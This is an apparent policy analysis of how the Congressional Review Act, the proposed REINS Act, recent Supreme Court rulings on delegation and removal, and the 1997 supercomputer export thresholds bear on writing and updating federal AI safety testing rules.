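By early August 2026, Congress had cancelled 43 agency actions under the Act, according to GAO's *FAQs on the Congressional Review Act*. It cancelled one in 2001, 16 across 2017 and 2018, three in 2021, 22 in 2025 and one in April 2026. Presidents had vetoed another 17 resolutions by December 2025. Barack Obama vetoed five, Donald Trump one and Joe Biden 11, according to Ballotpedia's *Trump signs more Congressional Review Act resolutions in 2025* (2025). None of the vetoed resolutions repealed a rule, according to Ballotpedia's *Federal agency rules repealed under the Congressional Review Act*.

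In 42 of the 43 cases, the agency had acted under an earlier President. The exception was a 2017 rule from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, whose director was still an Obama appointee. The Act has worked almost entirely as a way for a new President and a friendly Congress to undo what the previous administration did.

Agencies have timed their rules to avoid cancellation under the Congressional Review Act. The next Congress could review rules issued from August 16, 2024, so the Biden administration finished its most important ones early that year. White House officials screened later rules for the risk of cancellation. *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025*, published in The Regulatory Review, reports that Congress cancelled only two of the more than 100 major rules issued in the review period without a court-ordered deadline. Richard Revesz, who co-wrote it,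 ran the screening office, so he has an interest in calling the screening a success.

Five of the rules that Congress cancelled in 2025 were ones that agencies had to finish late in Biden's term because groups had sued and won court deadlines. If an AI law required a review of its tests every four years, and the deadline fell in the autumn of a presidential election year, Congress could cancel the updated tests in the same way.

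### California's emission waivers

The biggest fight over the Act concerned decisions that many people thought it did not cover. The Clean Air Act lets California set stricter vehicle-emission standards than the federal ones if the EPA grants a waiver, and other states can then adopt California's standards. In 2023, under Biden, the EPA granted a waiver that let California require a growing share of new trucks to produce no emissions. It granted two more in early January 2025, one for rules ending sales of new gasoline-only cars by 2035 and one for limits on smog-forming nitrogen oxides from heavy vehicles.

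The Biden-era EPA sent none of the three waivers to Congress. GAO had concluded in 2023 that such a waiver was an order, meaning a decision on one party's request, and that the Act covers only rules. It added that even if a waiver counted as a rule, it would fall under the Act's exemption for rules of particular applicability.

In February 2025 the EPA, now under Trump, submitted all three waivers to Congress as rules. Three senators asked GAO whether the Act applied. On March 6, GAO replied in *Observations Regarding the Environmental Protection Agency's Submission of Notices of Decision* (2025) that its earlier reasoning would apply to these waivers too. Senator Shelley Moore Capito, the Republican who chaired the environment committee, disagreed. She argued that anything an agency sends to Congress as a rule is a rule, according to Axios' *GOP may seek California reg repeal* (2025). Two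 House Republican chairmen said GAO's conduct undermined Congress's authority and began a review of it, according to *Comer, Guthrie Review GAO's Intervention in CRA Process*, a statement from the Office of Rep. James Comer.

In April the Senate parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, the chamber's nonpartisan adviser on procedure, sided with GAO. Under her reading, the resolutions did not qualify for the fast track. The House passed them anyway on April 30 and May 1. Senate Majority Leader John Thune had earlier acknowledged that defying the parliamentarian would weaken the filibuster, but he changed his position that spring. The parliamentarian can only advise, and a majority of senators can settle a dispute about the Senate's rules. On May 21 senators decided, in a series of procedural votes, that the waivers counted as rules. The Senate passed the three resolutions the next day, and Trump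 signed them on June 12. Six days later the White House sent GAO a legal defense of Congress's actions, the Office of Management and Budget's *Post-CRA Resolutions Response to GAO's March 6, 2025 Observations* (2025).

California and other states sued, arguing that Congress had in effect struck down state rules with a procedure meant for federal ones. That case was still pending in September 2026. By then the EPA had sent Congress several more California waivers, including one from 2009. On September 2, Judge Beryl Howell ordered the agency to undo that submission as far as it could, as Shepardson (2026) reported in *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules to Congress*. She wrote that the EPA "cannot say one thing to Congress while ignoring any consequence" of relabelling the waivers. Mindock (2026) reported in *A federal judge just suggested that EPA's Zeldin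 may have misled Congress* that she thought California was likely to win. Her preliminary ruling restrains the EPA but not Congress. On December 2, the Senate's floor schedule included a resolution against an EPA decision on California's standards for ships at berth, according to Newsroom America.

### How far back Congress can reach

In 2025 Congress also canceled six federal land-use plans outside the usual window, the oldest from 2022. The Interior Department had never submitted them because it did not think they were rules. Members of Congress asked GAO, which this time said they were rules, and the Senate treated GAO's opinion as the start of a new review period. In April 2026 Congress used the Act against a 2023 order that restricted mining in northern Minnesota.

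Supporters of this wider use can point to the Act's broad definition of a rule. Its sponsors said they wanted it to cover guidance and policy statements that agencies issue without public comment. Otherwise an agency could avoid review by choosing a different label. A post in the Yale Journal on Regulation argued that GAO had ignored the waivers' effect outside California, since other states can copy the standards and the EPA itself has called waivers nationally applicable. Joe Luppino-Esposito of the conservative Pacific Legal Foundation sees wider review as a way to make agencies answer to elected officials, as Brugger (2026) reports in *How Republicans supercharged a Clinton rule-busting law*.

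Critics worry that nothing now limits how far back Congress can go. The Regulatory Review article sees no logical stopping point before 1996 and warns that companies can no longer rely on old decisions, including the land plans behind existing oil and gas leases. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat, said that "every executive action ever taken can now be considered a rule". James Goodwin of the Center for Progressive Reform told Brugger that a creative majority could use the Act to get around the filibuster altogether. Capito expected similar cases to be "very, very rare".

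The case for reviewing the land plans is stronger than for the waivers, because GAO found that the plans met the Act's definition. With the waivers, an administration chose which of its predecessors' decisions to expose to review, and a Senate majority overrode both neutral bodies that had said the Act did not apply. Capito's prediction also looks weak, because the EPA sent Congress more waivers about a year later.

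This puts more than an AI agency's formal rules at risk. The agency's approval of a safety plan for one named model would traditionally be an order, which the Act doesn't cover, but a later administration could now try submitting it as a rule. Guidance on how to run a test would also be at risk. An AI agency could easily follow the advice in the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Continued Evolution of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) to notify Congress when it issues guidance, so that the review period starts and eventually ends.

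### One testing rule, two Presidents

Suppose an agency requires every developer of a frontier model to test before release whether the model can help users with biological weapons. The agency submits the rule in March, under a President who supports it. Opponents have 220 votes in the House and 51 in the Senate. They introduce a resolution, use the petition to get it out of a hostile Senate committee, and pass it in both houses, but the President vetoes it.

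An override takes two-thirds of those voting in each house, which means 290 of 435 representatives and 67 of 100 senators if everybody votes. The opponents are 70 votes short in the House and 16 short in the Senate, so the override fails and the rule can take effect once its 60 days are up. Congress has delayed the test, perhaps by a few weeks, and made its objection public.

Now suppose the agency had submitted the same rule in October of an election year and a President who opposed it took office in January. The carry-over gives the new Congress a full review period. The same 220 representatives and 51 senators pass the same resolution, and this time the President signs it. The rule is void, and the agency may not issue another like it.

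Democrats won both houses in November 2026, so from January 2027 they can pass resolutions against the Trump administration's rules if they vote together. Brugger expected a Democratic victory to lead to a series of vetoes, as happened under Biden.

### Cancelling without correcting

Congress can use the fast track only against a single rule in its entirety. If legislators like the biological-weapons test but think the compute threshold is too low, they can't use it to raise the threshold while keeping the test. They would need an ordinary bill, which usually takes 60 votes in the Senate. They might still get the agency to revise the rule by threatening a resolution, but only if the threat is credible.

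An agency can limit the effect of a cancellation by making its changes one at a time. The Congressional Research Service explains that an amendment counts as a separate rule, so cancelling it leaves the earlier version in force. If an agency replaced an outdated test with a harder one and Congress cancelled the replacement, developers would still have to run the old test.

The ban on similar rules is harder to plan for, because the Act does not define "substantially the same". By November 2021, agencies had reissued only two of the 20 rules that Congress had cancelled. In both cases, another statute still required a rule on the subject. The Labor Department took about two and a half years to replace a rule on drug tests for people claiming unemployment benefits. The Securities and Exchange Commission took almost four years to replace a rule on payments by oil and mining companies to governments.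 Both agencies worked out what Congress had mainly objected to and changed that.

A court first applied the phrase in August 2025. Congress had cancelled a broad 2016 privacy order from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which included a section on telling customers about data breaches. In 2024 the FCC issued a new order on breaches alone. In *Ohio Telecom Association v. FCC*, a federal appeals court compared the two orders as a whole and found them different enough. It added that even the breach provisions differed, because the new ones covered more services and gave companies more freedom in how they notified customers. The dissenting judge thought that Congress had rejected every part of the 2016 order, and that the majority had shown agencies how to evade the Act with small technical changes. Hart-Curran notes that the FCC has since had the case paused while it reconsiders its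 order, so the ruling may not survive.

Comparing whole rules helps an agency that reissues one piece of a large package, but it helps much less with technical updates, which are already narrow. If Congress cancelled a rule that only introduced a harder biological-weapons test, next year's harder test might look very similar. So the small amendments that protect the existing standard also make the ban more likely to apply to the next update. An agency could argue that new questions or a new scoring method made the test different, but developers would have a good reason to sue, and the agency might have to choose a worse test because it was easier to defend.

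The ban also has no expiry date. A simple majority in the Senate can impose it, but lifting it takes a new law, which normally needs 60 votes. Congress has to authorize the new tests after the cancellation, so a clause in the original AI statute allowing the agency to reissue them would not be enough. Congress could instead exempt certain updates from the Act, as it did for the Federal Reserve's monetary policy, but it would then lose its fast track for stopping a bad update.

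### Approval before a rule takes effect

Under the Regulations from the Executive in Need of Scrutiny (REINS) Act, a major rule would no longer take effect if Congress did nothing. Both houses would have to pass a joint resolution approving the rule, and the President would have to sign it. Versions of the bill give Congress 70 session or legislative days to do this, with limited debate and no amendments. If Congress did not approve the rule in that time, the rule could not take effect, and Congress could not use this special procedure for it again until after the next election. Other rules would stay under the existing system.

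| | Congressional Review Act | REINS Act, for major rules |
|---|---|---|
| Congress does nothing | The rule takes effect | The rule fails |
| The President supports the rule | Two-thirds of both houses can stop it | Majorities of both houses can save it |
| The President opposes the rule | Majorities of both houses can stop it | Two-thirds of both houses can save it |
| Congress wants to change part of the rule | It needs an ordinary bill | It needs an ordinary bill |

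The House passed versions in 2011, 2013, 2015, 2017 and 2023, mostly with Republican votes, but the Senate passed none of them. As a result, no court has ruled on whether the procedure is constitutional.

Opponents argue that prior approval would in effect bring back the one-house veto, because either chamber could block a rule by refusing to vote on it, and the President would have nothing to veto. They also object that one chamber could stop the President from carrying out an existing law that orders an agency to make a rule. The Congressional Research Service, discussing approval requirements from before 1983, accepts that they work much like vetoes in practice, although they are not strictly vetoes.

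Supporters reply that every approved rule would have gone through both houses and to the President, which is all that *Chadha* requires. Congress does not have to let agencies make binding rules at all, so it can limit them to proposing rules. This seems the better argument, because the House's vote in *Chadha* took away a right to stay in the country that the Attorney General had already granted. Under the REINS Act, an unapproved rule would never have bound anyone, and either house has always been able to stop a new law by not voting on it.

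The effect on speed is easier to predict. GAO counted 1,177 major rules over twelve years, or about 98 a year, and Congress would have to find time for each one it wanted to keep. At the pace of the 2025 and 2026 sessions, 70 session days would last about five months. METR's measure of AI ability would more than double in that time, and the wait would be added to the year or more that an agency usually needs to write the rule. Congress could act much sooner, but a test for AI models would compete for its time with rules on Medicare payments and power plants.

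The bill would let the President put a rule into effect for 90 calendar days in an emergency, so an urgent test could lapse about two months before Congress's deadline for approving it. Relaxing a major rule would also need Congress's approval unless the bill exempted deregulation, which would make it harder for a new administration to weaken AI tests on its own.

Smaller updates might avoid the vote, but a rule with an annual economic effect below $100 million still counts as major if it is likely to raise prices sharply or significantly harm competition or innovation. Replacing one set of test questions might not count as major, while lowering a compute threshold to cover dozens more companies probably would. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs decides which rules are major, so the President's staff would have a large say in which changes to AI standards needed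 a vote in Congress.

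## What courts require of a delegation: Loper Bright and Consumers' Research

Courts can strike down a rule even if Congress leaves it alone. A company that objects to a new test for AI models can argue that the agency misread its statute, that Congress delegated more power than the Constitution allows, or that Congress never clearly authorized so important a rule. Judges apply a different body of law to each argument. All three arguments depend heavily on the wording of the delegation, so careful drafting can keep many of these lawsuits from succeeding.

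### Who decides what a statute means

For forty years, under *Chevron* deference, named after a 1984 case, judges who found that Congress had not settled the meaning of a statute accepted the agency's reasonable reading, on the theory that Congress had left the choice to the agency. The agency could later switch to another reasonable reading. Agencies could therefore apply old statutes to new technology without going back to Congress, but the meaning of a law could also change whenever a new president took office.

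The dispute that ended *Chevron* was over whether herring boats had to pay for the federal observers they carried. In February 2020 the National Marine Fisheries Service required them to pay, relying on a 1976 law. The law allowed the agency to put observers on boats and named some fleets that had to pay for them, but the Atlantic herring fleet was not among these. The Foundation for American Innovation says the rule stretched a 44-year-old statute to a question its drafters never faced.

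At the oral argument in January 2024, Justice Elena Kagan asked the lawyers to imagine that Congress had passed a law on artificial intelligence. She said Congress would know the law had gaps, because it could hardly see a week ahead on the subject, and she thought it would want people who understood AI to fill them rather than judges.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, decided in June 2024, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for six justices that the Administrative Procedure Act requires judges to use their own judgment on questions of law. A judge has to find the best reading of a statute and may not treat an ambiguity as an implied grant of power to the agency. The Court did not decide whether the herring boats in the case had to pay for onboard observers, and sent that question back to the lower courts.

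This makes updating harder, because in the Court's view the meaning of a statute is fixed when Congress passes it. An AI law might cover any model trained with more than 10^26 operations but not say whether a company that trains a finished model further must count the operations the original developer used. Under *Chevron*, the agency could have answered no in 2027 and yes in 2029, once small companies had begun to make dangerous models this way. Now the courts would settle the question, and Congress would then have to amend the law to change the answer.

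Agencies keep some influence over how judges read a statute. Keane notes in *The Nondelegation Doctrine After Loper Bright* that judges may still give "due respect" to the executive branch's views, and that an agency's technical expertise can make its reading more persuasive. But Roberts added that an agency's reading is especially useful if the agency adopted it soon after the law passed and has kept it since. An agency that changes its reading because the technology has changed can therefore expect judges to give the new reading less weight.

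Express delegation gives an agency much more discretion. If Congress gives the agency power to define a term or fill in the details, a judge decides the limits of that power and checks that the agency reasoned properly, but leaves the choice to the agency. In the retrained-model example, adding "as the Secretary may define by rule" would let the agency change the counting method as often as it could complete a rulemaking.

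Lawyers disagree about how explicitly Congress must delegate the power to define a term. A statute can be ambiguous about both what a word means and who gets to define it. Keane discusses law professor Adrian Vermeule's argument that *Loper Bright* allows implied delegations, so the best reading of a statute may be that Congress left a definition to the agency without saying so. Keane sees this as a way to bring back *Chevron* and thinks it would usually violate the Constitution. Congress could avoid the dispute by delegating the definition expressly, which would add seven words to the statute.

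### How much guidance an agency needs

The Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, which may not pass that power on. Congress may leave an agency some discretion in carrying out a law if the law contains an *intelligible principle* to guide the agency. Courts have used this test since 1928. They look for the general policy the agency must pursue and the boundaries it may not cross. They expect more guidance when a power affects the entire economy than when the agency is only defining a type of grain elevator.

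The Supreme Court has struck down two statutory provisions for failing the test, both in 1935. One let the President ban shipments of certain petroleum products but gave no criterion for when to do so. The other let him approve "codes of fair competition" for whole industries, including one for New York's poultry trade. Keane points out that the second provision did contain limits, since a code could not permit monopolies or oppress small businesses. The Court has since upheld very broad instructions, such as regulating in the "public interest" or setting air-quality standards "requisite to protect the public health", although it read these in the context of the surrounding statute. The exact limit remains unclear, but almost every law has passed the test.

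The Supreme Court rejected the latest attempt to tighten the limits on delegation in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Under a 1996 law, telecommunications companies pay into a fund that subsidizes service for rural areas, people with low incomes, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Congress required contributions "sufficient" for this purpose but left the amount to the FCC, which sets it as a percentage of each company's revenue. The rate for the first quarter of 2022 was 25.2 percent. Consumers' Research, a nonprofit group, asked the FCC to set it at zero, arguing that Congress had unconstitutionally given away its power to tax.

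The challengers won in a federal appeals court and lost in the Supreme Court by six votes to three. Kagan wrote for the majority that "sufficient" sets a ceiling as well as a floor. A friend who was asked to order sufficient food for five people and ordered 500 boxes of pizza would not have followed instructions. Congress had also limited the money to services that were affordable, essential to education, health or safety, and already used by a substantial majority of residential customers.

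The challengers wanted Congress to set a number, such as a maximum rate. Kagan replied that a number may be too high to limit anything. A law that let the FCC collect up to $5 trillion would have passed their test, while a law with strict criteria but no number would have failed it. So Congress does not have to choose a compute threshold to delegate lawfully. It can describe the models it is concerned about and let an agency set the threshold.

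Her opinion is even more useful on updating rules. The 1996 law describes universal service as "an evolving level" of service that the FCC must redefine periodically as technology advances. The challengers thought this gave the agency unlimited discretion. The majority thought that if Congress had instead promised a landline in every home, the program would have become obsolete long ago. The FCC could fund different services over time because each still had to meet the same criteria. This reasoning strongly supports *adaptive rulemaking*, in which an agency plans from the start to revise its rules as evidence or technology changes.

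Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, thought the criteria were much looser than that. The FCC itself had written in 1997 that it must consider all the criteria but that a service did not have to meet every one. The agency had gone from debating touch-tone dialing in 1996 to paying for Wi-Fi on school buses. The rate companies paid had risen from under 4 percent in 1998 to nearly 37 percent in 2025.

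That last comparison exaggerates the growth, as Gorsuch partly conceded, because companies now earn less from the long-distance calls on which the FCC bases the charge. The majority calculated that, adjusted for inflation, contributions had grown only from $7.4 billion in 1999 to $8.4 billion in 2024. Measured from 1998, when some of the programs had barely started, spending nearly doubled. The FCC's statement from 1997 is a bigger problem for the majority. Kagan answered it by citing courts' duty under *Loper Bright* to read the statute independently, and held that a service must meet every criterion. The government's lawyer had already agreed to this reading in court.

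The Court thus upheld the delegation by reading it to give the FCC less discretion than the agency had once claimed. Keane objects to a similar reading in a 2019 case about a sex-offender registration law. Congress had let the Attorney General decide how the law applied to people convicted before it passed, and Kagan read this as a duty to register them as soon as feasible, though the provision does not mention feasibility. Keane argues that judges who supply a missing limit are legislating, and that they should strike the law down instead. The majority answered in 2025 that courts should read a statute as constitutional if they can. Legislators who leave the limits of a power vague may therefore find that a court has chosen limits they didn't want.

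The FCC's charge is also a rare example of a binding number that changes four times a year. The fund's administrator submits its spending estimate at least 60 days before the quarter starts and its revenue estimate at least 30 days before. The FCC reviews both, publishes the new percentage and has 14 days to change it, during which people can comment. The process is quick because the FCC's rules already contain the formula. An AI agency could adopt a formula for its compute threshold by ordinary rulemaking and then publish a new figure every quarter. Companies could still challenge the figure in court. Each of the FCC's percentages lasts only three months, too short for a lawsuit to finish, but the Supreme Court heard the case anyway because the same dispute would keep coming back.

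### Relying on private bodies

The administrator that prepares the FCC's estimates is a private nonprofit company owned by an association of telecommunications carriers. Consumers' Research argued that the FCC had let this company set the charge, which would violate a separate rule against giving government power to private parties.

Two Supreme Court cases about coal show how much power Congress can give private companies. In 1936 the Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. In 1940 it upheld a later law that let boards of coal companies propose minimum prices, which a government agency could approve, reject or change. The FCC's administrator resembles those boards. It cannot make policy, it has to ask the FCC about anything unclear in the rules, and its estimates have no effect until the FCC approves them.

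The challengers replied that the FCC approved nearly everything. The Supreme Court held that this did not matter as long as a recommendation could not take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given". Former FCC commissioners had said the approval rate was high because the administrator showed the FCC its figures informally before submitting them. That may well be true, but it also means the public misses much of the discussion.

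The ruling helps show how a law could use technical standards that outside bodies maintain. A federal law that adopted a private group's AI tests "as amended from time to time" would resemble the coal law that the Supreme Court struck down in 1936. The law would probably be valid if an agency had to approve each new edition, even if the agency approved every one within days. Whether an agency must approve private decisions also matters for the licensed private verifiers in the proposed FRONTIER Act.

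The law here could still change. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined the majority but doubted that the Constitution contains a separate rule against private delegation. In a footnote, Gorsuch noted a different problem that nobody had properly raised. Most of the administrator's directors represent groups with a financial stake in the program, and some lawyers think this violates the right to due process. A standards body run by AI companies would invite the same complaint.

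### When Congress has to speak clearly

A delegation that gives an agency enough guidance may still not authorize a particular rule. Under the *major questions doctrine*, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide matters of vast economic or political significance. The Supreme Court first relied on the doctrine by that name in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). In 2015, the EPA had issued a rule to move electricity production from coal towards natural gas, wind and solar power, under a part of the Clean Air Act that let it base emission limits on the "best system of emission reduction". Switching to cleaner sources is a system in the ordinary sense, but six justices held that the phrase was too vague to authorize the EPA to reshape the power industry. Justice Kagan argued in dissent that Congress writes broad provisions so that agencies can deal with large problems nobody foresaw.

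Her point applies to AI, because an agency that tries to regulate AI under a law that predates it will look much like the EPA did. Under the doctrine, Congress can still grant large powers, but an old and general grant is a poor basis for an ambitious new rule.

The Supreme Court considered the doctrine again in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. A 1977 law on emergency economic powers lets the President "regulate" imports. President Trump used it in 2025 to impose tariffs of at least 10 percent on goods from all trading partners. He raised one tariff on Chinese goods from 34 to 84 percent within a week of imposing it, and to 125 percent the next day. On February 20, 2026, six justices held that the law does not authorize tariffs. Roberts wrote that regulating and taxing are different powers, that Congress names tariffs explicitly when it delegates the power to set them, and that no earlier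 President had used the nearly fifty-year-old law to impose them.

The six disagreed about the major questions doctrine. Only Gorsuch and Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the part of Roberts's opinion that relied on it. Kagan, Jackson and Justice Sonia Sotomayor thought the ordinary tools for reading a statute were enough. Thomas, Alito and Justice Brett Kavanaugh dissented and would have allowed the tariffs. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) describes the result as three camps. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, counts four opinions that embraced the doctrine in different ways.

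The doctrine still has support on the Court. All three dissenters had joined the majority in *West Virginia*. Kavanaugh had also endorsed the doctrine for domestic matters in his separate opinion in *Consumers' Research*, where he observed that the Court had never applied it to national security or foreign policy. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett refused to exempt tariffs just because they affect foreign affairs. A rule on testing AI models before their release in the United States would be mostly domestic, so a court would probably require clear authorization for it if the stakes were large enough. The government would be more likely to avoid the doctrine if it could present a restriction as a national security measure.

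The tariff ruling also suggests that an agency with power to "regulate" AI developers probably could not tax them to fund its testing. The FCC can collect its charge because Congress expressly required carriers to contribute.

### Two clauses on AI safety

Congress often delegates with a phrase like "such rules as may be necessary". The law on securities markets lets the Securities and Exchange Commission make rules "necessary or appropriate" to carry out its duties, for instance. An AI law in that style might contain a single sentence:

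> The Secretary may issue such rules as may be necessary to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence.

The Foundation for American Innovation proposes a template that names the subject of the rules, lists what they must include, sets a deadline of 18 months and ends the power after ten years. With some criteria added, an AI clause built on it might read:

> The Secretary shall issue regulations establishing the tests that a developer must run before releasing a frontier model, including, at a minimum, tests of whether the model can help users make biological weapons or attack computer networks. The Secretary shall choose the tests that best predict serious harm on current evidence and review them every year. The Secretary may set the compute threshold for a frontier model between 10^25 and 10^27 operations, to cover the models most likely to cause such harm. The Secretary shall issue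 final rules within 18 months of enactment. The authority under this section ends ten years after enactment.

A lawsuit against the short clause would probably begin by disputing the meaning of "safety". The word might cover only protection from catastrophes, or it might also cover biased hiring software and chatbots that give bad medical advice. After *Loper Bright*, a judge would decide which meaning is correct, though the word "necessary" might leave the agency some freedom in how it pursues safety. Under the longer clause, a judge would still decide what counts as releasing a model, but the choice of tests would clearly belong to the agency, which could replace them whenever the evidence supported a change.

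The short clause might have an intelligible principle if the rest of the statute explained which dangers Congress had in mind. On its own, it would closely resemble the laws the Court struck down in 1935, because it covers a technology used throughout the economy and offers no criteria. The longer clause should pass easily. Its annual review works like the "evolving" standard the Court accepted for telecommunications. The agency changes the tests but applies the same criterion each time.

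The difference would be greatest if the agency did something drastic, such as requiring a license before anyone could train a large model. If its lawyers argued that a license was "necessary" for safety, they would be making the kind of argument that lost in *West Virginia*. The longer clause would not support a license either, but it would clearly support a testing rule that cost the industry billions of dollars, because Congress had asked for a testing rule.

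The longer clause's precision would leave gaps. It would not cover models that developers kept for internal use, and the agency could not respond if models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations became dangerous. The short clause at least gives the agency an argument for acting in such cases, although it might take years of litigation to learn whether courts accept it.

The template needs some changes before anyone uses it for AI. Eighteen months is a long wait for the first rule, because time horizons would lengthen 32-fold in that time at the growth rate that METR reported in November 2026. Congress could write a simple set of tests into the statute to apply until the agency replaced them. The template also leaves unclear whether existing rules stay in force when the agency's authority ends, which companies and courts would certainly dispute. And the phrase "at a minimum" sets no upper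 limit.

Montana's drafting law is better on that last point. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, every delegation there must include specific guidelines on "what the rules may and may not contain". The state's drafting manual also requires a bill that grants rulemaking power to mention it in the title. An AI law on this model could bar the agency from requiring a license or banning a model that has passed its tests. Opponents might then find the testing power easier to accept.

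### Why Congress keeps writing vague clauses

The Foundation thinks better drafting is easy. A committee could adopt the template without a new law, floor time or an agreement with the President. It could also use the report that accompanies a bill to list every rule the bill authorizes, and AI tools could help compile the list. Yet by August 2026, two years after *Loper Bright*, no committee or drafting office in Congress had changed how it wrote delegations. The Senate's drafting office last publicly updated its manual in February 1997.

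Neglect may explain some of this, but legislators also gain from vagueness. A member who wants strict tests and a member who wants almost none can both vote for "such rules as may be necessary". Each can tell voters that Congress has dealt with dangerous AI and blame the agency for whatever it does next. If the bill listed the required tests, they would have to argue over them before the vote, and the bill might fail. The template leaves the list blank, and the Foundation concedes that a rule's clarity will depend on how Congress fills it in.

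The Telecommunications Act of 1996 shows that Congress can agree on criteria for a changing technology. Those criteria have lasted thirty years, but Congress hedged by letting the FCC add principles of its own and by including the "public interest" among the factors to consider. Congress may have less incentive to hedge today. Under *Chevron*, a vague clause usually left the decision with an agency, which committees could summon to hearings and whose budget they controlled. Now it may leave the decision with judges, whom committees can't pressure in that way.

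The proposed list of rules would be useful for oversight but would carry little weight in court. In the tariff case, Jackson wrote in a separate opinion, which no other justice joined, that she would also consult committee reports to work out what Congress intended. Legislators should therefore put any limit they care about in the statute. This is harder than the Foundation's plan suggests, because a committee's careful wording can disappear when leaders negotiate the final bill.

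### Whom the agency answers to

It also matters who can direct the official using a power, however well Congress defines that power. Congress used to be able to keep some rulemaking at a distance from the President by giving the power to a commission of several members, usually from both parties, whom the President could remove only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court approved this arrangement for the FTC in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935).

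In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because keeping them was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against her six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled the 1935 decision. Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the President alone, so anyone else who exercises it must answer to him and be removable at will. Issuing binding rules, enforcing them and suing companies all count as executive power. Sotomayor argued in dissent that Congress had long been free to decide that some matters, such as nuclear energy and workplace safety, need expertise and some distance from party politics.

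The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the President can now probably remove members of dozens of commissions at will. The Federal Reserve is an exception. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided 5–4 on the same day, according to Ballotpedia, the Court left in place an order blocking Trump from removing one of its governors while her case continues. The Court has linked the Federal Reserve's position to the history of the early national banks. A new AI commission would have no comparable history, so Congress should assume that the President could replace its members at any time.

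This changes part of the bargain behind earlier delegations. Justice White thought that without the legislative veto, the FTC would answer directly to neither elected branch. It now answers to the President. In past removal cases, the Court has struck down the protection against removal and left the agency's powers in place, much as courts did with the veto. Gorsuch, who agreed with the result in *Slaughter*, asked whether Congress would have granted these commissions so much power if it had known the President would control them. He repeated his warning from the tariff case that Congress would struggle to take that power back.

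Roberts thought presidential control increased accountability because voters know whom to blame for a bad decision. He also argued that independent commissions were never free from politics and often became more obedient to Congress. But presidential control makes technical standards less stable. A new President could fire the commissioners who wrote a test for AI models and appoint others to weaken it, though the new commissioners would still need to complete a rulemaking and defend their reasons in court. Gorsuch also worried that several agencies that once acted separately could now put pressure together on a business that is out of favor with the White House.

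Congress can still make it harder for a commission to act. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a simple majority of votes, so that a member of the minority party has to agree. This would protect a good safety standard from sudden reversal, but it would also slow a needed update. The President could also fire the minority members, as Trump did at the FTC, and leave the commission unable to change anything until the Senate confirmed replacements.

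Bodies that only investigate and advise may be different. The Supreme Court noted that not every office Congress creates carries executive power, and contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature". Congress could perhaps protect members of a scientific panel from removal if the panel only tested AI models and recommended a compute threshold, and an official under the President's control decided whether to make it binding. If the statute required the panel to publish its recommendation and the official to answer it within 30 days, the President could still reject the threshold, but would have to do so publicly.

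## Export limits on fast computers: a threshold with a waiting period

In 1997 Congress passed a statute that set a computing threshold for exports of fast computers, which foreign governments could use to design nuclear weapons or break codes. The President could change the threshold, but each change took effect only after a waiting period for congressional review. Over the next nine years, presidents raised the threshold five times and then replaced the unit it was measured in.

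### Two billion operations a second

The export limits used a unit called *MTOPS*, or millions of theoretical operations per second. A formula called composite theoretical performance used a machine's design to estimate the most operations it could do each second, so a 2,000-MTOPS computer could in theory do two billion. GAO's *Export Controls* explained that a higher figure meant more raw speed but not necessarily better performance on a particular task.

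Since early 1996, American companies could sell computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a license to civilian buyers in about 50 countries that the government considered risky, including China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia. Sales to military buyers in those countries required a license above 2,000 MTOPS. Federal investigators then looked into whether IBM and Silicon Graphics had shipped machines between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS to nuclear-weapon design sites in Russia and China. According to the Wisconsin Project's *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers*, the House voted to tighten the rules and the Senate voted against, both by large margins, and negotiators from the two houses agreed on a compromise. It became part of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 1998, which President Bill Clinton signed on November 18, 1997.

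Under the compromise, a company had to notify the Commerce Department before exporting any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to one of these countries. The department had 24 hours to tell the other agencies involved. If any of five senior officials objected in writing within ten days, the company needed a license. Otherwise, it could ship the computer. The government also had to check on every such computer after delivery.

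The President could set a new level after sending a report to four congressional committees. Each report had to address whether other countries already sold computers up to the new level, all the military uses of such computers, and the effect of those uses on national security (*50 U.S.C. § 4604*). The new level could not take effect until 180 days after the report. *Chadha* allows this kind of report-and-wait requirement. The administration had wanted a wait of 30 to 60 days. William Reinsch, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, predicted that the "absurdity" of the provision would soon become obvious.

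### Five increases in two and a half years

In *Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting a Report*, Clinton (1999) announced the first increase in the threshold. He called the 180-day wait too long for such a fast-moving industry and asked for 30 days. On October 30, 2000, Congress cut the wait to 60 days for all later reports. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2003), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, give the earlier wait as 120 days, but that was the wait for taking a country off the list.

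The dates below come from the presidents' letters and Commerce Department notices, except the first effective date, which is calculated from the length of the waiting period.

| President's letter | New level | Time since the previous step | Required wait | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Set by the act) | 2,000 MTOPS | – | – | November 1997 |
| July 23, 1999 | 6,500 MTOPS | 20 months | 180 days | January 2000 |
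| February 15, 2000 | 12,500 MTOPS | 7 months | 180 days | August 14, 2000 |
| August 30, 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | 6 months | 180 days | February 26, 2001 |
| January 18, 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | 5 months | 60 days | March 20, 2001 |
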